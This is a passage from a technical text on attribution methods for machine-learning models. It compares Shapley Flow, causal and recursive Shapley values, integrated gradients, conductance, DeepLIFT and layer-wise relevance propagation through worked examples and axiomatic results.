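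- Switch each input independently. The season then gets zero credit, although changing the season would change the prediction.
- Count only the orders in which causes come before their effects, and let the effects follow their causes. These are the asymmetric Shapley values that Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019. The season gets all the credit, and the sprinkler gets none, although turning it off would also change the prediction.
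- Count every order, and define ν(S) as the expected output after an intervention sets the variables in S. These are the causal Shapley values that Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020. The season, the sprinkler and the wetness all get credit, but they have to share it.

Dividing credit among variables makes each one's share depend on how many the analyst lists. One of Wang and colleagues' checks uses a chain of four variables, each an exact copy of the one before, and a model that uses only the last. If the first variable goes from 0 to 1, independent switching gives the four variables 0, 0, 0 and 1, and asymmetric Shapley values give them 1, 0, 0 and 0. Causal Shapley values, computed against a single reference, give ¼ to each. With ten variables in the chain, each would get 1/10, although the first would still fully control the output. Shapley Flow gives a credit of 1 to every edge along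 the chain.

### The axioms, and conservation as a consequence

A cut divides the graph's nodes into a data side, which contains all the sources, and a model side, which contains the output. It consists of the edges that cross from the data side to the model side, and no edge may lead back. Choosing a cut means deciding which part of the system to call "the model". Independent switching corresponds to the cut right next to the model's formula, and asymmetric Shapley values correspond to the cut right after the sources. Wang and colleagues use this to recast a dispute over whether explanations should be true to the model or true to the data as a disagreement about which cut to use.

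In their setup the players are edges, and a coalition is an ordered list of edges that have already passed on their updated values. They require four things of the credit φ(e) of each edge e:

- Efficiency: on every cut, the credits sum to f(x) − f(x′).
- Linearity: the credits for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the credits for each model.
- Dummy: an edge gets zero credit if updating it never changes the output, whatever came before.
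- Boundary consistency: an edge that belongs to two cuts gets the same credit from both.

Linearity also allows averaging over many references, as in DeepSHAP.

Conservation at each node follows from efficiency and boundary consistency. Take a node v that is neither a source nor the output. Choose a cut with all of v's parents on the data side and v and its children on the model side. Now move v across to the data side. The edges into v leave the cut, the edges out of v join it, and every other edge stays. Boundary consistency keeps the credits of the edges that stay unchanged, and efficiency gives both cuts the same total:

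Σ(into v) φ + Σ(stay) φ = f(x) − f(x′) = Σ(out of v) φ + Σ(stay) φ

Subtracting the shared sum leaves **Σ(into v) φ = Σ(out of v) φ**.

Layer-wise relevance propagation works in the opposite direction, requiring conservation at every unit and deriving the total from it. Once each edge has a single credit, conservation at every unit is equivalent to having the same total across every cut, because moving one node at a time can turn any cut into any other.

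So conservation determines as little here as it did there, but Wang and colleagues prove that only one assignment satisfies all their axioms. Linearity lets them break any payoff into simple games whose payoff is 1 if the updates begin with a particular list of edges. The dummy axiom allows only the last edge on that list to receive credit. The general form of the efficiency axiom sets the amount by averaging the final payoff over all permitted orders with equal weight. This equal weighting replaces the symmetry axiom of the ordinary Shapley value, so the uniqueness result depends on it and on which orders one permits.

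### The algorithm

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, restate the procedure with memory slots. Every node keeps one slot for each parent, and each slot initially holds that parent's reference value. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Add an extra source that feeds all the original sources, and start there.
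2. Choose an order for the current node's outgoing edges and take the first edge.
3. Copy the node's current value into the child's slot. The child recomputes its own value, using whatever its other slots hold.
4. Continue from the child in the same way, all the way to the output, before returning to the next edge.
5. Each time a path reaches the output, add the resulting change in the output to the credit of every edge on that path.
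6. Repeat for all possible orders and average.

This is a depth-first search, and it visits a node once for every path that leads to it. An edge's credit is therefore the sum of the credits of all paths through it.

Depth-first orders make the credits consistent across cuts. Suppose the output is an OR of x₁ and two copies of another source, z, and both sources go from 0 to 1. If we treat everything after z as a black box, x₁ and z each get ½. If we open the box and let the three edges that now carry the change update in any order, x₁ gets only ⅓. A depth-first search finishes both of z's branches before it moves on, so x₁ keeps its ½ and the copies get ¼ each. With depth-first orders, adding detail to the model doesn't change the credit upstream of that detail.

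### One variable that copies another

Let x₂ copy x₁, let the output be x₁ OR x₂, and let x₁ go from 0 to 1. The graph has a direct path from x₁ to the output and an indirect path through x₂. There are two orders:

- If the direct edge updates first, the output rises to 1 and the direct path gets 1. The update through x₂ then changes nothing.
- If the edge to x₂ updates first, x₂ becomes 1, the output rises to 1 and the indirect path gets 1. The direct edge then changes nothing.

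Each path averages 0.5, so all three edges get 0.5 credit. The two edges out of x₁ form one cut and the two edges into the output form another, and the credits on each cut sum to 1.

| Method | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values that ignore the graph | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 1 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley values, single reference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley Flow, sum of outgoing edges | 1 | 0.5 |

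The last row sums to 1.5 because x₁'s credit includes the 0.5 that passes through x₂. With Shapley Flow, one can add credits along a cut but not over all nodes.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the edge credits show what would happen if a single causal link broke. In this example, breaking either link into the output leaves the output at 1, yet each link has a credit of 0.5. The credit is an average over the case where the other path has already updated and the case where it hasn't, and only one of these matches the actual state of the system.

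### Tests on linear models and health data

For linear models Wang and colleagues could compute the right answers. They defined the direct effect of a variable as its weight in the model times its change from the reference. They defined its indirect effect as the change in the output when an intervention moves the variable to its actual value and the effects follow, which therefore includes the direct effect. One test used random ten-node graphs with random linear relations. The other used a national health and nutrition survey with 18 measurements of 9,932 people, from which a model predicted survival. The errors below are mean absolute errors over 1,000 test examples:

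| Method | Direct, nutrition | Direct, synthetic | Indirect, nutrition | Indirect, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent switching | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| On-manifold | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The on-manifold method fills in each unswitched input with values that are typical given the switched ones, so it uses correlations instead of a causal graph.

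Shapley Flow has zero error, but the test favours it. Every other method produces one number per variable, and the table compares that number with two different targets, so none of them could have had zero error throughout. The table does show that the edge credits recover the known effects in the linear case. It doesn't test the averaging over update orders, because in a linear model any single order gives the exact answer.

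For the nonlinear case, Wang and colleagues trained boosted trees on the nutrition data and sampled 10,000 orders for each method. One person was 40, and the reference person was 35. Independent switching gave age a credit of 0.10 towards a higher predicted risk of death, and the asymmetric method gave it 0.16. Shapley Flow accounts for the difference by tracing part of the effect of age through blood pressure. The on-manifold method gave age −0.26, as if being older were protective. It sometimes switches the person's low serum magnesium first, and people with that magnesium level tend to be older than 40, so setting the age to 40 then counts as lowering it.

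Wang and colleagues found no public implementation of asymmetric Shapley values, so they took the values here from Shapley Flow's own source edges, where the two methods agree by definition. The asymmetric values are therefore not an independent check.

Edge credits were also informative on census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For one person, all the node methods gave age almost no credit. Shapley Flow showed that age's effects along different edges had opposite signs and nearly cancelled.

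### What a wrong graph does to the credits

All these results depend on a causal graph that the user must supply. Wang and colleagues drew the nutrition graph by hand, with age, race and sex as sources, and they call it an oversimplification. They fitted each relation with boosted trees and gave each variable a noise node for whatever the fit didn't explain. The true effects in these data are unknown, so the example shows how the methods differ but not which credits are correct.

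The Shapley Flow paper responds that causal relations are well established in fields such as medicine, and that methods for estimating graphs are improving. Its main argument is that the other methods also assume a graph but don't state it. Independent switching, for example, assumes that no input affects another. The argument is right, but an explicit graph can still be wrong, and checking conservation won't reveal the error. In the OR example, suppose x₁ actually copies x₂. The reversed graph gives x₂ a total of 1 and x₁ a total of 0.5, and every cut again sums to 1. Observations alone can't show which graph is right, because the two variables are always equal in the data.

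### Inherited and intrinsic credit

Janzing and colleagues ask for something else again, which they call intrinsic causal contribution. If a late train A delays train B, and B delays train C, they want to know how much B added to the delay it inherited from A. They write each variable as a function of its parents and its own independent noise, then substitute these functions into one another until the target depends only on the noise terms:

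Xₙ = Fₙ(N₁, …, Nₙ)

The contribution of variable j is the Shapley value of its noise Nⱼ, where the payoff for a set of noise terms is how much knowing them reduces uncertainty about the target. Uncertainty here is either variance or entropy, and the contributions sum to the target's full uncertainty. A hypothetical intervention gives this a causal meaning without access to the noise. It sets a variable to the value that its own equation would produce with a fresh random draw of the noise. This preserves the variable's usual dependence on its parents, which a standard intervention removes.

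In the OR example, x₂ copies x₁ without adding noise, so its intrinsic contribution is zero. If x₁ is a fair coin, it accounts for the output's entire bit of entropy. Causal Shapley values give x₂ a share even after Janzing and colleagues convert them to measure uncertainty, because these values include the effect of setting x₂ while x₁ is free.

Shapley Flow can also express intrinsic contributions. If each variable Xⱼ has a noise node Nⱼ and the output's value is replaced with its uncertainty, the credit on the edge from Nⱼ to Xⱼ is the intrinsic contribution of Xⱼ. Conservation then means that the credit a variable passes on equals the credit it receives from its parents plus its intrinsic contribution. Janzing and colleagues still prefer their own definition, because Shapley Flow's depth-first orders make it much more complicated.

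Intrinsic contributions also depend on the graph. If x₁ is left out of the OR example, x₂ becomes a source and gets all the credit. The contributions depend, too, on equations that observations can't always determine. Suppose X and N are fair coins. If Y is 1 exactly when X and N differ, X contributes half a bit to Y. If Y simply equals N, X contributes nothing, although X and Y have the same joint distribution in both cases. Janzing and colleagues defend this by comparing X to a text, N to a key and Y to the encrypted text. The original text contributed to the encrypted one even if nobody without the key can detect it. They conclude that several notions of causal influence should coexist, since each involves different interventions.

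### Recursive Shapley values

Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021), in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, also put conserved credit on edges, and they cite Bach and colleagues' work on relevance propagation for the conservation requirement. Their recursive Shapley value starts with the whole effect at an added source and divides it among that source's outgoing edges. It then divides each later node's credit among that node's outgoing edges according to the Shapley values of a game. In this game, the value of a set of edges is the credit the node would have received if only those edges had passed on the change.

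Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, extend the method to graphs with noise. They prove that it is the only method that satisfies four axioms: conservation at every node, equal credit for outgoing edges that are interchangeable in the node's game, zero credit for redundant edges, and linearity. They motivate it with Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects, each of which measures the change from activating one path while the other stays at its reference. When x₂ copies x₁ and the output is x₁x₂, both effects are 0, although the output rises from 0 to 1. If the output is x₁ OR x₂ instead, both effects are 1. The recursive method and Shapley Flow both give each path ½ in both cases.

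But the two methods can disagree. Let m = x₁ + x₂, let a and b be copies of m, and let the output be a²b. If both sources go from 0 to 1, m goes from 0 to 2 and the output goes from 0 to 8.

- Shapley Flow updates one source at a time, so m passes through 1. The output's rise from 0 to 1 gives a and b 0.5 each, and its rise from 1 to 8 gives them 4.5 and 2.5. The totals are 5 and 3.
- The recursive method compares outputs with each of m's two outgoing edges on or off. With only one edge on, the output stays at 0, so the edges are interchangeable and get 4 each.

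Both divisions conserve credit at every node, and each is the unique solution to its own axioms. If we delete x₁ and x₂ and make m the source, Shapley Flow also gives 4 and 4. Its boundary consistency therefore prevents detail added downstream from changing the credit, but detail added upstream can still change how credit divides further down.

### Expanding a neural network into its graph

Wang and colleagues designed Shapley Flow for relations among input features. They distinguish it from DeepLIFT and from conductance (a way of crediting hidden units), both of which they say implicitly assume linearity and continuity. But they note that a model can itself be expanded into a graph, and Singal and colleagues name neural networks as an application of their own method. The graph inside a network is known exactly, which removes the hardest practical objection, that the causal graph must be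 known in advance.

Expansion would also avoid some of the problems of the layer-by-layer rules. If the inputs are independent sources, Shapley Flow gives them their ordinary Shapley values, however the hidden layers compute the function. For the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), with a zero reference, each input gets 8 however the product is bracketed, whereas the shares under AttnLRP's equal-split rule depend on the bracketing. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) at (4, 1), the inputs get their exact Shapley values instead of DeepSHAP's approximation, because the search computes the output with only one input changed from its reference value.

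Shapley Flow conserves credit everywhere in the graph, but its credits don't chain. Finding the credit of a path requires running the graph through to the output, so one can't compute the shares for each layer separately and multiply them.

The computation also grows very quickly. Ten inputs can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so Wang and colleagues sampled the orders. Sampling doesn't reduce the number of paths, and a single depth-first pass follows every one. A fully connected network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units has 784 million paths to one output.

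Singal and Michailidis report similar difficulties with the recursive method, where the number of steps needed for exact computation can grow exponentially with the number of edges. They used sampling to estimate the credit of one edge in networks of product units. The estimate with 900 samples took about 90 seconds for three layers of seven nodes and about seven hours for five such layers. They suggest sampling the paths as well. Their definition also allows a node to hold a vector, so a whole layer could serve as one node. This would make the graph far smaller, but the credits would no longer distinguish the units within a layer.

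## Gradient × input and integrated gradients: one chains, the other adds up

Shapley Flow needs the network's output after every partial change, which takes too much computation for a large network. Gradient × input and integrated gradients need only derivatives, which standard software already computes. Gradient × input chains across layers, but its credits often don't add up to the total change in output. Integrated gradients' credits always do, but applying the method to each layer separately and chaining the results can give a different answer from applying it to the whole network.

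### Where gradient × input loses credit

Gradient × input also applies to hidden units. A unit with activation aₖ gets the credit aₖ ∂f/∂aₖ, so the derivative has the same role as DeepLIFT's multiplier. Derivatives follow the chain rule, so the inputs' credits don't depend on how the network is divided into parts. But the chain rule doesn't guarantee that the credits add up to a particular total.

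Sundararajan and colleagues show the problem with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Like the saturating network in the discussion of DeepLIFT, the function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so gradient × input gives x no credit at x = 2. The credit drops from 1 to 0 as x crosses 1.

In a ReLU network, we can work out exactly where the missing credit is. Treat every bias as an extra input. If we double the inputs and the biases together, every sum and every ReLU output doubles too, so the network has degree 1 in all of them jointly, and Euler's identity gives

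Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ ∂f/∂bₖ = f(x)

The input credits therefore add up to the output minus the bias credits. The example has two biases, one inside the ReLU and one outside, both equal to 1. At x = 2 the ReLU is off, so the inside bias gets 0 and the outside bias gets 1, which is the whole output. At x = 0.5 the outside bias gets 1 and the inside bias gets −1. These cancel, and x gets the full output of 0.5. So in a ReLU network, the credit missing from the inputs under saturation goes to the biases, because a flat output gets its value from them.

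### Why the epsilon rule gives the same credits

Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule of layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to gradient × input if all the nonlinearities are ReLUs. The equivalence holds when the denominator includes the bias and ε is small enough to ignore.

The proof works backwards from the output. Suppose that every unit k in some layer has relevance Rₖ = aₖ ∂f/∂aₖ. This is true at the output, where both sides equal f(x). If unit k is active, its activation equals its weighted sum zₖ, so the two cancel in the rule:

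rᵢₖ = (aᵢwᵢₖ / zₖ) · aₖ ∂f/∂aₖ = aᵢwᵢₖ ∂f/∂aₖ

An inactive unit has no relevance and a derivative of zero, so it adds nothing on either side. Summing over k gives aᵢ ∂f/∂aᵢ, the same formula one layer down.

Layer-wise relevance propagation conserves the total here only if the biases' share is counted. Without that share, the sum of the inputs' credits differs from the output by the same amount as under gradient × input. The objection that gradient × input's credits don't add up to the output therefore applies equally to this version of the epsilon rule.

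The equality is specific to ReLUs. For the hyperbolic tangent at z = 2, the epsilon rule's ratio of output to argument is 0.48, while the derivative is 0.07.

### Integrated gradients and its proof of completeness

In symbols, integrated gradients averages the derivatives between the reference x′ and the actual input x as follows:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

To prove completeness, consider how fast the output changes as α grows. By the chain rule,

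d/dα f(x′ + α(x − x′)) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the credits on the right. In the saturating example, the derivative is 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2. Its average is ½, so x gets a credit of 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in the output.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise using completeness to test the approximation, by comparing the total credit with the change in the output and adding points if the two don't match.

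The proof requires the derivatives to exist almost everywhere on the line, but in a network with ReLUs they may not. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 1) and reference (0, 0). The two inputs are equal all along the line, and the function has no partial derivatives where they are equal, so integrated gradients is undefined.

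Software still returns an answer, which depends on how the programmer wrote the function. Suppose the software sets the derivative of the ReLU at zero to 0. Computing the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) then gives credits of 0 and 1, while computing it as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) gives 1 and 0.

Near the ridge the credits exist but are unstable. At (1.01, 1) all the credit goes to x₁, and at (1, 1.01) it all goes to x₂. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that ReLUs and maxima can make the credits change arbitrarily fast with the input. It also proves a limit on the rate of change for networks whose gradient varies at a limited rate. Integrated gradients removes the jump in the saturating example, but it can still have jumps elsewhere.

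### Two networks that compute one function

Sundararajan and colleagues justify implementation invariance by defining attribution as assigning blame for the output to the inputs, a definition that does not involve hidden layers. They argue from axioms because they could find no experiment that distinguishes a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from artifacts of altering the input.

They test the principle on two networks:

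- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks compute the same function, although one subtracts 1 after the ReLU on x₁ and the other subtracts it before. If x₁ is at least 1, the order makes no difference. If x₁ is below 1, the input to the output ReLU is zero or negative in both networks, so both return 0.

At the input (3, 1) both outputs are 1, and at the reference (0, 0) both are 0. On the line between them, the inputs are 3α and α, and both outputs equal ReLU(2α − 1). The outputs are zero on the first half of the line. On the second half, their derivatives are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Integrated gradients therefore gives 3 × ½ = 1.5 and 1 × (−½) = −0.5 on both networks. Approximating the integral with too few points makes the total wrong. With only five, at α = 0.2, 0.4, …, 1, the credits are 1.8 and −0.6, which sum to 1.2 instead of 1.

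The other methods give the following credits:

| Method | x₁ in f | x₂ in f | x₁ in g | x₂ in g | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP-0, bias counted | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP-0, bias left out of the denominator | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
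| Shapley values | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Gradient × input gives credits that sum to 2, although the output is 1. The missing −1 is the credit of the bias.

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the average slope of each ReLU. In f, the argument of the output ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the slope is ½. In g, both rise from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1. The ReLU on x₁ in g rises from 0 to 2 while x₁ rises by 3, so its slope is 2/3. x₁ gets a credit of 3 × ½ = 1.5 in f and 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 in g.

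Without the bias in the denominator, layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output of 1 in the ratio 3 to −1 in f and 2 to −1 in g. The Shapley values are averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be switched on. Switching on x₁ first raises the output to 2, and x₂ then lowers it to 1. Switching on x₂ first has no effect, and x₁ then raises the output to 1.

The table shows that Sundararajan and colleagues' criticism of DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, that they break implementation invariance, holds for some propagation rules but not others. When the bias is counted among the contributions to each neuron, LRP-0 equals gradient × input on every ReLU network. It is therefore implementation invariant on these networks, but the input attributions don't sum to the output.

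RevealCancel passes on this pair but fails on others. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) at (4, 1), it attributes 1.6 to x₁ and 0.4 to x₂. A network with two copies of x₁ can compute the same function as ReLU(2x₁ − x₁ + x₂ − 3). There, x₁ makes a positive contribution of 8 and a negative one of −4, and RevealCancel's attributions become 1.56 and 0.44.

### Chaining integrated gradients layer by layer

Since integrated gradients gives attributions that sum to the change in output for any function, we could apply it to each layer of g separately and chain the results with multipliers. The hidden units v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 1) and v₂ = ReLU(x₂) go from (0, 0) at the baseline to (2, 1) at the input.

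- In the first layer each unit has one input, so completeness alone determines the credits. x₁ gets 2 for the change in v₁, and x₂ gets 1 for the change in v₂. The multipliers are 2/3 and 1.
- In the second layer, the output is ReLU(v₁ − v₂). On the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), v₁ is always the larger, so the ReLU is active all the way. The derivatives are 1 and −1, and the credits are 2 and −1.

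Chaining gives x₁ a credit of 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 and x₂ a credit of −1. These match the DeepLIFT credits, although every step used integrated gradients.

The discrepancy arises because the straight line between the inputs doesn't stay straight in the hidden layer. When the inputs are 3α and α, the hidden units are v₁ = ReLU(3α − 1) and v₂ = α. For the first third of the way, v₁ stays at 0 while v₂ rises to ⅓. Then v₁ rises three times as fast as v₂ and overtakes it at (½, ½), halfway along. Until then, the output is zero. The straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) misses this stretch, so the second layer's credits describe a path that the hidden units didn't follow when the inputs moved together. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that the earlier layers turn the path of the input into a curve in the hidden layer.

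In f, the hidden units are 3α and α, so their path is straight and chaining gives the correct values, 1.5 and −0.5. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximated integrated gradients well in most of their tests, especially on simple models. Comparing the two networks shows that the error comes from a hidden unit that stays constant for part of the path and then changes.

### Conductance follows the bent path

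One can avoid the error by using the actual path of the hidden units. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, call the resulting credit **conductance**. They start from integrated gradients for the inputs, and use the chain rule to pick out the part that flows through a hidden unit y:

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

All the derivatives are taken at the same point of the input path. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplify this. Since xᵢ − xᵢ′ is the rate at which input i moves, the sum over inputs is the rate at which y moves:

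**Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y)(dy/dα) dα**

This is integrated gradients for the hidden layer, taken along the curve instead of a straight line. In g, the output changes only on the stretch after (½, ½). There v₁ rises by 1.5 and v₂ by 0.5, so their conductances are 1.5 and −0.5, the same as the credits of x₁ and x₂.

To see that every layer carries the same total, sum over its units:

Σⱼ Cond(yⱼ) = ∫₀¹ Σⱼ (∂f/∂yⱼ)(dyⱼ/dα) dα = ∫₀¹ (df/dα) dα = f(x) − f(x′)

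Conductance also conserves credit at each unit. The connection from y to a unit w in the next layer gets the credit ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂w)(∂w/∂y)(dy/dα) dα. This satisfies Bach and colleagues' two conservation equations, because summing it over all w gives Cond(y) and summing it over all y gives Cond(w).

Both factors in the integral matter. Dhamdhere and colleagues compare conductance with an earlier measure, internal influence, which averages ∂f/∂y but leaves out how much y changes. If a network computes y = −x and returns y, its output at x = 1 is −1. Conductance also assigns −1 to y, but internal influence assigns it +1.

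"How Important Is a Neuron?" also compares conductance with gradient × activation, which is gradient × input applied to hidden units and so assigns zero attribution to a unit whose effect has saturated. Conductance credits such a unit for the part of the path from baseline to input where it raised the output.

In one test, Dhamdhere and colleagues used each measure to select a few filters, groups of hidden units that detect the same pattern across an image, and trained a classifier on those filters alone. Over four tasks with five image categories each, the average accuracies were:

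| Measure | 5 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Conductance selected the most useful filters, but with 20 filters its lead over gradient × activation was only about 3 points. The test also uses only the ranking of the filters, so it can't show whether their credits need to add up.

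Conductance does not let one explain a layer by itself. The second layer of g receives (0, 0) at the reference and (2, 1) at the input, but these values alone don't determine its credits. If an earlier layer had moved v₁ and v₂ in a straight line between the same endpoints, their conductances would be 2 and −1 instead of 1.5 and −0.5. In the lending pipeline from the discussion of DeepLIFT, the bank could not divide its decision among the scores it receives by looking only at the applicant and the reference applicant. It would need the scores of every applicant on the path between them, and the companies would have to agree on that path.

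Following the path also takes time. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 images because their implementation scaled badly. The simplified formula lets standard software compute the credits of a whole layer, but it must still be evaluated at many points along the path. On a network for handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues measured 564 seconds with 10 points and 1,083 seconds with 100, compared with about 15 seconds for DeepLIFT. They note that better batching would narrow the gap.

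A hidden unit that rises and falls again along the path can get negative credit, even if it ends at its reference value and the output never decreases as the unit increases. Suppose the output is y₁y₂, and y₂ rises steadily from 0 to 1 while y₁ rises steadily from 0 to 1 and then falls steadily back to 0. The output is 0 at both ends. The conductance of y₁ is −0.5, because y₁ rose while y₂ was small and fell while y₂ was large, and the conductance of y₂ is 0.5. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule would give y₁ nothing. Whether y₁ should get credit depends on whether we want to compare only the two endpoints or also count what happened between them.

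### Should credit depend on the wiring?

The two networks show that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule isn't implementation invariant. Shrikumar, its lead author, concedes this in the 2018 paper with Su and Kundaje, because DeepLIFT uses the network's internal structure to assign credit. But the general explanation that Sundararajan and colleagues offer for the failure is wrong as they print it. They say that the chain rule fails for ratios of finite changes, so that in general

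Δf/Δx ≠ (Δf/Δh)(Δh/Δx)

where h is a hidden variable. If h is a single number that changes, Δh cancels and the two sides are equal. With a single input, summation-to-delta fixes the multiplier however many hidden units there are, so the failure needs at least two inputs. Between f and g, half a unit of credit moves from x₂ to x₁.

Their example nevertheless supports a stronger conclusion than they draw from it. Consider any method that meets three conditions:

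1. At every step, the credits sum to the change in the step's output.
2. Each term of a weighted sum gets credit for its own change.
3. Each step has one multiplier per input, computed from the values at the two endpoints, and the multipliers chain.

Networks f and g contain only weighted sums and functions of one variable. The first condition determines the attributions for the functions of one variable, since only one input can receive credit, and the second determines them for the sums. The method must therefore give 1.5 and −0.5 on f and 2 and −1 on g, so it can't be implementation invariant. Changing the rules for individual units can't fix this unless the new rules violate one of the conditions.

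Each method that passes the test gives up one of these properties. Gradient × input produces attributions that don't add up to the required totals. RevealCancel uses separate multipliers for positive and negative changes. Integrated gradients, conductance and Shapley values all use outputs at points between the two endpoints.

A defender of DeepLIFT can reply that an explanation should also cover the network's wiring. The idea of attribution doesn't rule this out, and Lundstrom and colleagues remark that one could widen its definition to include the implementation. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn favour invariance because credits might otherwise carry information about the architecture, but someone debugging a network may want that information.

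Credit for hidden units has to depend on how the network is wired. Suppose y₁ and y₂ both copy x, and the output is 10y₁ − 9y₂, so the network returns x. At x = 1, with a zero reference, the conductances are 10 and −9. If the weights were ½ and ½, the network would compute the same function, but both conductances would be ½. A method that ignored this difference would be useless for studying hidden units. It is therefore reasonable to require implementation invariance only for input credits.

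The reply is weaker for f and g. The hidden units of f are u₁ = ReLU(x₁) and u₂ = ReLU(x₂). Suppose we switch each network's hidden units between their reference and actual values. In both networks, the output is 2 when only the unit for x₁ is at its actual value, 0 when only the unit for x₂ is, and 1 when both are. The Rescale rule assigns the two networks different credits even though these interventions have the same effects in both. So it is hard to argue that 2 and −1 describe something about how g works that 1.5 and −0.5 leave out.

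Invariance is also limited to networks that agree on every possible input. If two networks agree on every real photograph but disagree on the darkened versions between a photograph and a black image, integrated gradients could give them different credits for the same photograph.

Wang and colleagues claim that Shapley Flow conserves credit at every node and is implementation invariant, and they derive the invariance from boundary consistency. The claim holds on the two networks if x₁ and x₂ are independent sources. In both, every edge on the path from x₁ to the output ReLU gets 1.5 and every edge on the path from x₂ gets −0.5. Conductance has both properties too, because its input credits equal those of integrated gradients. Conservation inside the network is therefore compatible with invariance at its inputs, although neither method's credits chain.

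### What makes integrated gradients unique

Integrated gradients is one of many **path methods**, which integrate the gradient along some curve from the reference to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims about these methods, both of which needed correction. The first was that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy property and implementation invariance. The second was that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry, which means that it gives equal credit to two interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal references.

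The claim about path methods relies on a theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004 about dividing the cost of a project among its participants. In that setting, the cost never falls when someone demands more, and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that neither assumption holds for neural networks. Without them, a method can satisfy all four axioms even if its path doubles back.

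For example, let the output be x₁x₂ and go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by this route:

(0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1) → (½, 1) → (½, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1)

x₁ rises only while x₂ is 0, which has no effect, and falls by ½ while x₂ is 1. Its credit is −½, and that of x₂ is 1.5. The credits sum to 1 as required, but x₁ gets negative credit for increasing in a function that never decreases. No average over paths that move steadily towards the input could produce this result, although Friedman's theorem allows only such averages.

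Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim with an additional axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative credit if the output never falls as inputs move from their reference values towards their actual ones. For functions with continuous derivatives, they prove that the methods satisfying this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy property are exactly the weighted averages over paths that never double back. The key step is to add a linear function to the network's output, steep enough that the sum never decreases. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity lets them subtract the added part. They extend the result to ReLU networks, provided the paths don't run along the kinks. They leave open whether all methods that satisfy only the original axioms are averages over paths that may double back.

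The repaired theorem still doesn't single out integrated gradients. The Shapley value also qualifies because it is an average over the n! paths that switch on one input at a time.

The claim about symmetry failed for a different reason. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that Lerma and Lucas found counterexamples in 2021. Symmetry restricts a path only when two inputs have equal values and equal references. A method can follow the straight line in those cases and some other curve in all the rest. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then prove four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies:

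| Deciding condition | What it requires | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Affine scale invariance | Changing an input's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the credits unchanged | A single steadily moving path, symmetry |
| Proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, each input's credit from a zero reference is proportional to its value | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity |
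| Symmetric monotonicity | An input with a steeper slope everywhere gets at least as much credit per unit of change, even when comparing different inputs of different functions | Linearity, completeness, the dummy property |
| Rule for products of powers | Each input gets credit in proportion to its exponent | Credits for polynomial approximations approach the credits for the function |

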